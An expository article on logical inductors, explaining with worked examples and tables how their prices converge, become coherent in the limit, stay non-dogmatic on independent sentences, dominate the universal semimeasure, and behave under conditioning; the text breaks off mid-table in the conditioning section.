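# Logical inductors: what their prices converge to, how long convergence takes, and what limits it

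## What a logical inductor is

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treat each probability as a price at which anyone may buy or sell a bet on the sentence. They require only that no betting strategy that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited money from these prices while risking a limited sum. From that condition they derive formal versions of ten further properties that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning about mathematics.

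### Uncertainty about a digit of π

Most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd. The digit is not random, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Anyone who knows a formula for π has all the information needed to determine the digit and lacks only the computing time. A coin toss in another room is different, because no amount of thinking will reveal how it landed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

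Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of 1/10 for the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, even if nobody has computed that digit. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues take φ to be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that "1+1=2" cannot be true while φ is false. So φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and φ probability 0. The law applies whether or not anyone has proved the implication.

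Enforcing the law only after someone has proved the implication gives no guidance about which probabilities to use before then, which is the whole difficulty. Nor can a computer follow the law in full. *Embedded Agency* notes that no computable distribution assigns probabilities consistently with a sufficiently rich theory.

### How the idea developed

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, a book that treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief. Good also suggested weakening the demand for coherence so that a limited reasoner could meet it. Haim Gaifman defined full coherence precisely in 1964. Under his definition, probabilities on sentences are coherent when they come from a single probability distribution over all the ways the axioms could hold. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic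 personal probability*, an essay first published in 1967, began with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under the standard theory, that person must compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking was challenging the Dutch book argument, the standard defence of the probability laws, which holds that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to make such a set of bets, so immunity to every Dutch book requires knowing every logical fact. Both Hacking and Eells wanted a weaker requirement. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any solution had to take account of computational complexity, the study of how much work problems take. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these ideas in their 2016 paper by keeping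 the Dutch book and limiting the bookmaker to fast algorithms. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson described the result as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

### Prices, worlds and traders

The setting starts with a theory Γ, a consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A deductive process is a computable list of sentences proved from Γ that grows each day, and D_n is the finite list reached by day n. In the paper's standard example, D_n holds every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The truth assignments compatible with all of the lists must be exactly those compatible with Γ.

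A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. The price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, is the cost in dollars on day n of a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence φ is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. They require explicit entries to separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For instance, most people could work out whether a sum of fifteen or twenty ones is even, but they would have to stop and count.

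Plausible worlds give shares a value before any proof arrives. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the Boolean rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. The Boolean rules ignore the internal structure of an equation or a statement beginning "there exists", so on an early day "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds. Such worlds are ruled out as D_n grows. The test is deliberately weak because a limited reasoner can check Boolean consistency on finitely many sentences but has no general way to check consistency with Γ.

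A trader is a strategy that each day issues orders to buy and sell, at that day's prices, in amounts that may depend on the prices so far. Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. Garrabrant and colleagues give this order as an illustration:

| Sentence | Price | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" | 90 cents | 4 |
| "1+1≠2" | 5 cents | −3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | −1 |

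The order costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. In a world where "1+1=2" is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares are worthless and the trader owes 4 dollars on what it sold, so it loses 6.47 dollars in total. Once the deductive process includes "1+1=2", it rules out all such worlds. The trader is then ahead by 0.53 dollars if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by 1.53 dollars if it is false.

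In general, if a trader buys s_i(φ) shares of φ on day i, its net worth after n days according to a world W is

sum over days i ≤ n and sentences φ of s_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 or 0. Collect these figures for every day n and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a floor but no ceiling: some fixed sum is the most the trader ever stands to lose in any plausible world, while its possible gains pass every bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

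A logical inductor can lose a million dollars to a trader without being exploited, as long as its losses to that trader do not grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The criterion therefore does not constrain the prices on any particular day.

### Two ways to exploit a bad market

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents on every day for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the sentence enters the deductive process. Before then some plausible worlds make it false, and in those worlds the trader has thrown away everything it spent, n/2 dollars by day n. From day t on, every plausible world makes the sentence true, and the n shares are worth n dollars against the n/2 paid. With t = 100, in dollars:

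| Day | Cash | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99 | −49.50 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 | −50 | +50 | +50 |
| 1,000 | −500 | +500 | +500 |

The trader's worth never falls below −$49.50, and after day 100 it rises by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market. If the proof had arrived on day one million instead, the floor would have been about −$500,000, and the trader would still have exploited the market. The definition doesn't take into account how long the trader waits or how much money it ties up in the meantime. This is convenient for proving theorems, but it is also a large part of why those theorems give so little information about timing.

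A trader exploits the market only if its plausible worth has a lower bound as well as no upper bound. Suppose the same trader buys one share a day, again at 50 cents, of a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Some plausible world always makes that sentence false, so the trader's lowest plausible worth after n days is −n/2 dollars. That amount falls without limit as n grows, so this trader does not exploit the market.

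A trader can still profit from sentences of that kind by trading them in combination, and this is how the criterion constrains their prices. Let φ and ψ be two sentences, neither provable in PA, whose disjunction "φ or ψ" is provable. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. While worlds with both sentences false remain plausible, it may lose the 5 dollars. Once the disjunction appears in D_n, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader is then up by at least 5 dollars, although neither bet will ever pay out on its own, and it can repeat the purchase without limit if the prices stay the same. The simplest case is a sentence and its negation. "φ or not φ" holds in every plausible world from the first day, so a trader who could buy both for 50 cents together would never be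 at risk.

### Why trades must be continuous

The amounts a trader buys must vary continuously with the prices. The paper builds these amounts from past and present prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by a number close to zero. One example strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which are true in exactly the same plausible worlds. If the prices differ by δ, the strategy buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. The payouts cancel whether or not φ is true, leaving a sure profit of δ × δ. If the gap is 10 cents, the strategy buys and sells a tenth of a share and makes 1 cent. The size of the trade falls continuously to zero as the gap closes.

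The rule is needed because of self-reference. A theory as strong as PA can express sentences about computations, including the one that produces the prices. So there is a sentence χ that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and worthless, so they should sell. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise will trade at every price. Suppose instead that the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and varies its trade linearly in between. It then does nothing at exactly 50 cents, and the market can post that price. In effect, a continuous trader responds to prices only with finite precision.

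Many proofs about logical inductors begin with a discontinuous trader, such as one that buys whenever the price is below 0.3, because such traders are easy to describe. Garrabrant and colleagues then replace it with a continuous trader that does nearly the same thing, so the continuity requirement complicates their proofs more than it weakens their results.

### Why "efficient" means polynomial time

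A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The traders' running time must be limited if the prices are to be computable. No computable rule gives more than 1/2 to every theorem of PA and less than 1/2 to every sentence PA refutes. So on any day, a trader with unlimited running time could search until it found a theorem priced at 50 cents or less, or a refutable sentence priced at 50 cents or more. It could exploit any computable market by trading one share of that sentence, waiting for the deductive process to settle it, and starting again.

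The exact limit is much less constrained. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties. For example, a polynomial-time trader that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. They say that allowing traders only about n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write in a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition".

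The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The proof constructs one with the logical induction algorithm (LIA), which each day searches for prices at which a weighted combination of traders has almost nothing to gain. On any one day, LIA gives non-zero prices to only finitely many sentences. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still defines a logical inductor in the same terms, as one answer to how one program might hold graded confidence about another's behaviour before the first has a proof.

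### Three senses of running longer

A "day" is a position in a sequence and has no fixed length, so a later day may take enormously more computation than an earlier one. Most theorems about logical inductors count in days. Converting days into computing time requires working out how much computation a particular algorithm uses. We also need finite-time bounds to say how good the prices are by a given day, and so far these bounds come mainly from related methods. Even if we count in days, "running the inductor longer" can mean three things.

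Convergence can refer to the successive prices of a single sentence φ, such as the twin prime conjecture. The prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), ... approach a limit, P_∞(φ), and the limits for all sentences together are coherent in Gaifman's sense. The proofs of both results show that the market would otherwise be exploitable. Impossibility proofs restrict what anyone can compute about how soon the prices get close to the limit.

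It can also mean pricing a new sentence every day, the nth sentence on day n. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and φ_n might be the claim that it does so on input n. Each φ_n is short and can be proved by running the program, but the run may take far longer than n days. Only the price on day n counts for φ_n, so later days don't help with it, and later sentences may be harder. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, again by constructing a trader who would otherwise grow rich, that P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, however long the proofs take to find. They call this learning in a timely manner. The theorem doesn't specify how many days the prices take to get close to 1.

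A reasoner can behave well in the first sense without behaving well in the second. For example, it could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 only when a proof turns up. The price of every theorem would end at 1, as it should. But if the proof of the nth theorem in a sequence always arrived after day n, the reasoner's price for that theorem on day n would always be 0. The 2016 paper uses this example to make the point that getting theorems right early is hard, even though getting them right in the limit is easy.

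The remaining sense is reading the prices only on widely spaced days, with the nth reading on day 2^(2^n). The first four readings fall on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and the fifth falls after more than four billion days. The Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that the prices on those days, set against the deductive process on the same days, form a stronger kind of logical inductor that resists traders with exponential running time. Results of this sort carry a guarantee over from ordinary days to much later ones. This works because a computation that is exponentially long in n is short relative to 2^(2^n), so a trader too slow for day n is fast enough by the day of the nth reading.

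## How the price of one sentence settles

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence φ in the language converges to a limit P_∞(φ), even if the theory neither proves nor refutes φ.

A reasoner that learns theorems a few at a time may never settle on a probability for a sentence. The Alignment Forum post *All mathematicians are trollable* considers reasoners that start from a computable probability distribution and condition it on proofs as they arrive, in a way the post calls naturalistic. Whoever chooses the order of the proofs can stop the probabilities from converging, and for many sentences can push the probability up or down as far as they like at any time. A logical inductor's prices can't swing like this forever, because each swing gives some trader a chance to make money.

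### Buying low and selling high

Suppose the price of φ never converges. Because the price stays between 0 and 1, it must keep returning close to at least two different values. So there are rational numbers p and ε > 0 such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others.

The proof sketch in the 2016 paper uses a trader that waits for a price below p − ε, buys one share, waits for a price above p + ε, and sells. Each round trip gains at least 2ε. With p at 40 cents and ε at 10 cents, the trader buys for less than 30 cents, sells for more than 50, and makes more than 20 cents each time. It never risks more than the cost of one share, and the price never stops swinging, so its profits grow without limit. These profits don't depend on whether φ is true, because the trader sells each share rather than waiting for it to pay out.

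This trader breaks the continuity rule because its orders jump from zero to a whole share when the price crosses a threshold. To fix this, it could buy a little whenever the price is low and sell whenever it is high, but it may then accumulate shares if the price stays low for many days in a row.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that buys 10 shares on consecutive days and sells them, then does the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on. Suppose it always buys at 30 cents and sells at 50. It makes 2 dollars on the first batch. It then spends 30 dollars on the second, so it would be down 28 dollars if φ turned out to be false at that point. Selling that batch puts it 22 dollars ahead, but it then spends 300 dollars on the third, which raises its possible loss to 278 dollars. With a fourth batch of 10,000 shares, the possible loss would be 2,778 dollars. The trader profits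 on every batch, but its lowest plausible worth falls without limit. Exploitation requires a lower bound on that worth, so this trader does not exploit the market.

### The trader that works

The full proof deals with both problems by using a trader that always holds between zero and one share. Write h for the number of shares it held at the end of the previous day. On day n it trades

t_n = (1 − h) × B(P_n(φ)) − h × S(P_n(φ))

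shares, where a negative number means a sale. B is 1 when the price is p − ε or lower and 0 when the price is p − ε/2 or higher, with a straight line between. S is 0 when the price is p + ε/2 or lower and 1 when it is p + ε or higher, again with a straight line between. The trader therefore buys some fraction of the share it has room for when the price is low, sells some fraction of what it holds when the price is high, and does nothing in the middle.

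With p = 0.40 and ε = 0.10, buying starts just below 35 cents and reaches full strength at 30. Selling starts just above 45 cents and reaches full strength at 50. The trader does nothing on day 1. A made-up run of prices from day 2 on gives the following results, in dollars:

| Day | Price of φ | Shares traded | Shares held | Worth if φ is false | Worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −0.192 | +0.408 |
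| 3 | 0.28 | +0.4 | 1 | −0.304 | +0.696 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 | −0.304 | +0.696 |
| 5 | 0.47 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.116 | +0.484 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.214 | +0.214 |
| 7 | 0.30 | +1 | 1 | −0.086 | +0.914 |
| 8 | 0.52 | −1 | 0 | +0.434 | +0.434 |

If φ is false, the shares are worthless, so the fifth column also shows the trader's cash. After two round trips, the trader has 43.4 cents and no shares.

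To show that this works for any sequence of prices that keeps swinging, the proof puts a lower bound on the cash. The cash on day n is minus the sum of t_i × P_i(φ) over all days i up to n. Comparing each price with p turns this into

cash = (sum of t_i × (p − P_i(φ))) − p × (shares held).

The trader buys only when the price is at least ε/2 below p, and sells only when it is at least ε/2 above p. In both cases t_i × (p − P_i(φ)) is at least ε/2 times the size of the trade. The trader never holds more than one share, so

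cash ≥ (ε/2) × (total shares traded so far) − p.

The first term on the right is never negative, so the trader's cash never falls below −p, which is −40 cents in the example. The trader never holds a negative number of shares, so its worth in any world is at least its cash and has the same floor of −p.

Whenever the price drops below p − ε, the trader buys until it holds one whole share, and whenever the price rises above p + ε, it sells everything. If both happen infinitely often, the total number of shares traded grows without limit, and so does the trader's cash. The trader then exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. So the price must converge.

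In the table the trader bought two shares and sold two, so the bound guarantees 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 dollars at the end, less than half of what the trader made. In general the bound guarantees ε for each full round trip, compared with 2ε in the sketch. The difference comes from the trades that the continuous version makes before the price reaches the outer thresholds. The smaller gain is enough for the theorem, because any fixed gain adds up without limit if the trader can repeat it forever.

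The trader must also be efficient. Its strategy for day n is a formula built from about 3n short definitions covering all the days so far, and a program can write it out in polynomial time. The market's prices appear in the formula as variables that the trader doesn't have to calculate, so the trader is efficient even if the market's own algorithm is extremely slow. No one has to know the right values of p and ε for a given market, because there is a separate trader for every sentence and every pair of rational numbers p and ε, and none of them can exploit a market that meets the criterion.

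This proof doesn't refer to the deductive process, and its bound on the trader's cash holds in every world, plausible or not. The theorem therefore applies to any computable order of theorems arriving, even one that a hostile program chooses day by day based on earlier prices, provided the market is a logical inductor for that order. LIA can meet this condition because its prices on day n depend only on theorems that have arrived by day n. The hostile program can still move a price by a large amount many times, but not infinitely often.

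### Finitely many swings, on no particular days

The same form of argument recurs throughout the theory. We assume that the prices go wrong in some specified way, by more than a fixed amount, infinitely often. We then describe an efficient trader that would profit each time while keeping its possible losses within a limit. This trader would exploit the market, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor, so the prices go wrong in that way only finitely often. The conclusion can't be any stronger, because a trader can make a finite profit of any size without exploiting the market.

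LIA's construction limits how many swings there can be. The algorithm works from a numbered list of traders and combines them with weights that halve at each place on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the combination always gains less than 1 dollar, and that the other traders in it can lower the total by at most 2 dollars. A trader in place k that never risks a full dollar therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. The trader above meets this condition and earns at least ε on each round trip. If it were in place 20 and ε were 10 cents, its gains would stay below about 6.3 million dollars, so the price could make at most about 63 million round trips after day 20.

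This limits the number of swings but not when they happen. A price could stay at 30 cents for a billion days, spend the next trillion at 50 cents, and then return to 30, and the trader would have made only one round trip. Even after the price had held steady for a very long time, an observer couldn't conclude from the theorem that the last swing was over. No computable rule can settle this question for all theorems at once, for reasons connected with the halting problem.

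### Why the limits fit together

Convergence alone would allow the limit prices to be nonsense. Every price could converge to 0.5, for example, including the price of "1+1=2". Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, limit coherence. They use a result of Gaifman's, that prices on sentences come from a single probability distribution if they meet three conditions:

- If Γ proves φ, the price of φ is 1.
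- If Γ refutes φ, the price of φ is 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the price of φ plus the price of ψ.

For theorems the trader is simple. Suppose Γ proves φ but P_∞(φ) is less than 1 − ε. Because the price converges, it eventually stays below 1 − ε, and eventually φ is true in every plausible world. From day s on, once both conditions hold, the trader buys one share of φ every day. Each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so by day n the trader has made at least ε × (n − s). If the limit were 0.97, the trader would make nearly 3 cents a day forever. When Γ refutes φ and the limit price is above 0, the trader sells a share each day instead.

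The condition on mutually exclusive sentences takes three orders at once. Suppose the prices of φ and ψ have settled at 30 and 25 cents, while "φ or ψ" has settled at 45 cents, which is 10 cents too low. The trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for 55 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 45. It then has 10 cents in hand, and the shares pay out as follows:

| World | Owed on φ and ψ | Received on "φ or ψ" | Net, with the 10 cents |
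|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | +$0.10 |
| Only φ is true | $1 | $1 | +$0.10 |
| Only ψ is true | $1 | $1 | +$0.10 |
| Both are true | $2 | $1 | −$0.90 |

The trader loses money only in the last row, where φ and ψ are both true. Once the deductive process has established that φ and ψ exclude each other, no plausible world has both true, so the trader is certain to make 10 cents every day. If "φ or ψ" is too expensive instead, the trader reverses all three orders.

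All of these proofs depend on the convergence theorem. If the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" kept moving, the combination might be too cheap one day and too expensive the next, and a trader that placed the same orders every day could lose. Once the prices have settled, the trader can place orders of a fixed size, which meets the requirement that orders vary continuously with prices. Its program has to contain the starting day s. We may be unable to work out s, but the proof only requires that such a program exist, and one exists for every whole number s.

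In their 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this method to the standard Dutch book argument. A classical bookmaker needs only one set of bad prices on one occasion to show that a reasoner is incoherent, while a trader here needs the same or a similar mispricing to recur infinitely often.

### A distribution over completions

The limit prices form a probability distribution over the completions of Γ. A completion consistently assigns true or false to every sentence in the language and makes every theorem of Γ true. PA leaves some sentences undecided, so it has many completions, which differ on those sentences. P_∞(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from the distribution makes φ true.

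Two undecided sentences are enough to show what this involves. Suppose Γ allows all four combinations of truth and falsehood for φ and ψ, and the limit prices of the combinations are:

| | ψ true | ψ false |
|---|---|---|
| φ true | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| φ false | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The limit prices must be 0.6 for φ, 0.3 for ψ, and 0.7 for "φ or ψ". A third sentence would split each of the four cells in two without changing that cell's total. There are infinitely many sentences, so the splitting never ends, but Gaifman's result guarantees that a single distribution agrees with the limit prices at every stage.

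The familiar laws of probability follow from the three conditions. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so their limit prices add up to 1. If Γ proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so the limit price of "φ or not ψ" is P_∞(φ) + 1 − P_∞(ψ). No price exceeds 1, so P_∞(φ) can't be greater than P_∞(ψ). This law prevents ordinary probability theory from expressing doubt about a digit of π. A logical inductor obeys it only in the limit, after the deductive process has settled the digit.

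### How little convergence asks

The trivial procedure of pricing every sentence at 0 until a proof of it is found, and at 1 from then on, also converges, since each price changes at most once. Its limit prices match those of a logical inductor on every sentence that Γ decides. For those sentences, then, the limit theorems guarantee nothing beyond what anyone could get by waiting for a proof or disproof.

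The trivial procedure fails on undecided sentences. If Γ neither proves nor refutes φ, the prices of φ and "not φ" both stay at 0 forever, although the price of "φ or not φ" goes to 1. A trader can buy a share of φ and a share of "not φ" for nothing every day and gain a dollar a day without risk.

Limit coherence excludes the trivial procedure, but logical inductors were not the first computable method to achieve it. Garrabrant and colleagues credit an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 with the same property. Being both computable and coherent is still an advantage, since not every proposal is both. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues suggested a way of assigning probabilities, and Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computable process can even approximate it.

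Coherence in the limit also allows very poor prices along the way. For example, of the two claims that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7, at most one is true. A reasoner could still price both at 1 until the program finished running, correct itself that day, and be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor could make this mistake too, since it concerns a single input and ends on a definite day. But it couldn't repeat the mistake forever on inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, because a trader could sell both claims for each new input and profit when the program finished.

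## Sentences that are never proved or refuted

Some sentences are independent of the theory Γ, meaning that Γ neither proves nor refutes them. The deductive process never outputs such a sentence or its negation, but the sentence's price still converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. More generally, P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if Γ does not prove φ, and greater than 0 if Γ does not refute φ. They call this property non-dogmatism.

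Non-dogmatism extends Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under that rule, a reasoner assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability off 0 or 1. A logical inductor may still break the rule on particular days, because non-dogmatism concerns only the limit of its prices.

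### Spending a dollar by halves

Suppose Γ does not refute φ, but the price of φ converges to 0 anyway. The proof sketch in the 2016 paper uses a trader with one dollar. It buys a share when the price falls below 1/2, another when the price falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. If it pays the full threshold price each time, its position in dollars is:

| Shares held | Price of latest share | Total spent | Worth if φ is false | Worth if φ is true |
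|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 | +2.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | −0.9375 | +3.0625 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.99902 | −0.99902 | +9.00098 |

The trader never spends its whole dollar, so its worth stays above −$1 in every world. If the price of φ goes to 0, it falls below every threshold, and the trader keeps buying shares forever. Because Γ does not refute φ, on every day there is some plausible world where φ is true, and each share is worth $1 in that world. The trader's highest plausible worth therefore grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

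If φ is independent, the shares never pay out, so the trader never collects these profits. They still count as exploitation because the definition depends on what the trader's holdings are worth in plausible worlds, not on cash received, and the falling price keeps the trader's total spending below a dollar.

The argument doesn't work if Γ refutes φ, because once the refutation arrives, φ is false in every plausible world and further shares of φ add nothing to the trader's worth. Applying the same argument to "not φ" gives the upper bound on the price of φ.

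The guaranteed distance from 0 can be extremely small. A trader of this kind in place 20 on LIA's list, where gains stay below about 6.3 million dollars, could collect about 6.3 million shares. That would only prevent the price from settling below about 2^(−6,300,000), a decimal that begins with almost 1.9 million zeros.

### Theories with infinitely many axioms

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. If an inductor starts from pure logic and a symbol "∈" with no fixed meaning, non-dogmatism keeps the limit price of each ZFC axiom above 0. But this alone would allow the axioms to be independent, each with probability 1/2. The first n axioms would then all hold with probability 2^(−n), and the whole theory would have probability 0.

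Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism. For any sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... that a computer can list and that are jointly consistent with Γ, there is a single ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, let φ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the limit prices of these conjunctions never fall below ε, so the worlds that satisfy all of ZFC have total probability at least ε.

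The proof uses a separate trader for each whole number k. Trader k buys shares of sentences in the sequence, up to k + 1 shares in total, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1). Trader 99, for example, buys up to 100 shares for less than a cent each, so it can't lose more than a dollar. If no ε worked, the price of some sentence in the sequence would eventually fall low enough for trader k to buy its full quota. The sentences can all be true together, so some plausible world would make every share worth a dollar and put trader k at least k dollars ahead.

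None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each has a ceiling on its gains. But an efficient trader can combine them at reduced sizes. It uses trader j × 2^j at a scale of 2^(−j), for every j:

| Trader | Scale | Most it can lose | Plausible gain, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 8 | 1/4 | $0.25 | $2 |
| 24 | 1/8 | $0.125 | $3 |
| 64 | 1/16 | $0.0625 | $4 |

The possible losses total at most a dollar, while the possible gains are unbounded. The combination would exploit the market, so some ε must work.

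### Occam bounds

The same method gives a minimum limit price for every sentence that Γ does not refute, and the minimum is higher for simpler sentences. Write κ(φ) for the prefix complexity of φ, the number of bits in the shortest input prefix that makes a fixed universal computer output φ. (A universal computer is one that can run any program.) Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

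P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ))

whenever Γ does not refute φ. Whenever Γ does not prove φ, the limit price is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). They call these the Occam bounds.

The paper gives no value for C. If C were 0.01, the limit price of an independent sentence with a complexity of 10 bits would lie between about 0.00001 and 0.99999. At 30 bits, the lower bound would be about one in a hundred billion. Whatever C is, ten extra bits reduce the lower bound by a factor of 1,024. Using a different universal computer to measure complexity changes κ by a limited amount, so the bounds still hold with a different C.

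In the proof, each trader divides its dollar among all the sentences of the language and spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on φ. Because κ is prefix complexity, these amounts add up to at most 1. No program can compute κ exactly, but the traders only need estimates of 2^(−κ(φ)) that rise towards the true value.

### Predicting a sequence of observations

An inductor can also price claims that have nothing to do with mathematics. Suppose its language includes symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, ... that do not occur in Γ, each standing for a yes-or-no observation. The limit price of "not b_1, and b_2, and b_3, and not b_4, and b_5" is then the probability that the observations begin 01101. Γ neither proves nor refutes this sentence or any of the individual symbols.

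The universal semimeasure, which grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is a standard ideal for predicting such sequences, though no computer can calculate it exactly. It averages over all programs that could be producing the bits, giving shorter ones more weight. It predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a fixed amount of error. It is called a semimeasure because some programs stop producing bits, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

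Let M(σ) be the probability that the universal semimeasure gives to sequences beginning with the string σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that for some constant C > 0,

P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

for every finite string σ. This C is not the one in the Occam bounds, and again they give no value. If it were 1/1,000, P_∞ would never give the actual observations less than a thousandth of the probability that M gives them, even after ten billion bits.

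Suppose every observation is a 1. M's probability for a run of n ones stays above some positive number for all n, so the limit price of "the first n bits are all 1" does too. This price never rises as n grows, so it converges to a positive number, and the conditional probability that the next bit is a 1 approaches 1. Someone using the limit prices would therefore learn the pattern from the observations, although on any finite day the prices might still be far from their limits.

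The dominance is strict, because M doesn't dominate P_∞. The proof uses a numbering of all programs and a set of strings defined by it. Bit n of each string must be 1 if program n halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 if it halts on input 0 with output 0. Otherwise bit n may be either. These requirements are consistent, and a computer can list them by running all the programs in parallel, so by uniform non-dogmatism P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of strings that meet all of them.

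M gives this set probability 0. Suppose instead that it gave the set 10%. Every string in the set would then begin with one of a finite list of openings whose total probability is at most 12%. A program could contain that list and approximate M from below. To choose bit n, it would wait until its approximation gave at least 8% to strings that extend these openings, then pick the value with the larger share, which would have at least 4%. If that value were wrong, at most 12 − 4 = 8% would remain for the set, contradicting the assumed 10%. So the program would get every bit right, but computability theory shows that no program can compute such a string.

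In their 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues give the completions of PA as another example. P_∞ gives positive probability to the strings that encode them, and M does not. Conditioning M on more and more axioms of PA is therefore not a reliable way to get probabilities for arithmetic, because the probability M gives to all the axioms so far shrinks to 0, and the conditional probabilities may be ill-behaved.

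### Adding an axiom

Conditioning works for a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ in the usual way, as P_n(φ and ψ) divided by P_n(ψ), but cap it at 1 because early prices may be incoherent. For example, if "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents on day 17 and ψ cost 1 cent, the uncapped conditional price would be 1,200%.

"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's prices conditional on a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the theory Γ with ψ added as an axiom. This property is called closure under conditioning. It also holds when infinitely many axioms are added one per day, if a program can list them efficiently. Conditioning an inductor for pure logic on the axioms of Peano arithmetic therefore gives an inductor for Peano arithmetic.

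The proof copies trades from the conditional market into the original one. Suppose ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, so φ costs 25 cents given ψ. To copy the purchase of one share of φ at that conditional price, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells a quarter of a share of ψ. Each side comes to 10 cents, so the trade costs nothing overall. It pays out as follows:

| World | Received on "φ and ψ" | Owed on ψ | Net |
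|---|---|---|---|
| ψ is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ and φ are true | $1 | $0.25 | +$0.75 |
| ψ is true, φ is false | 0 | $0.25 | −$0.25 |

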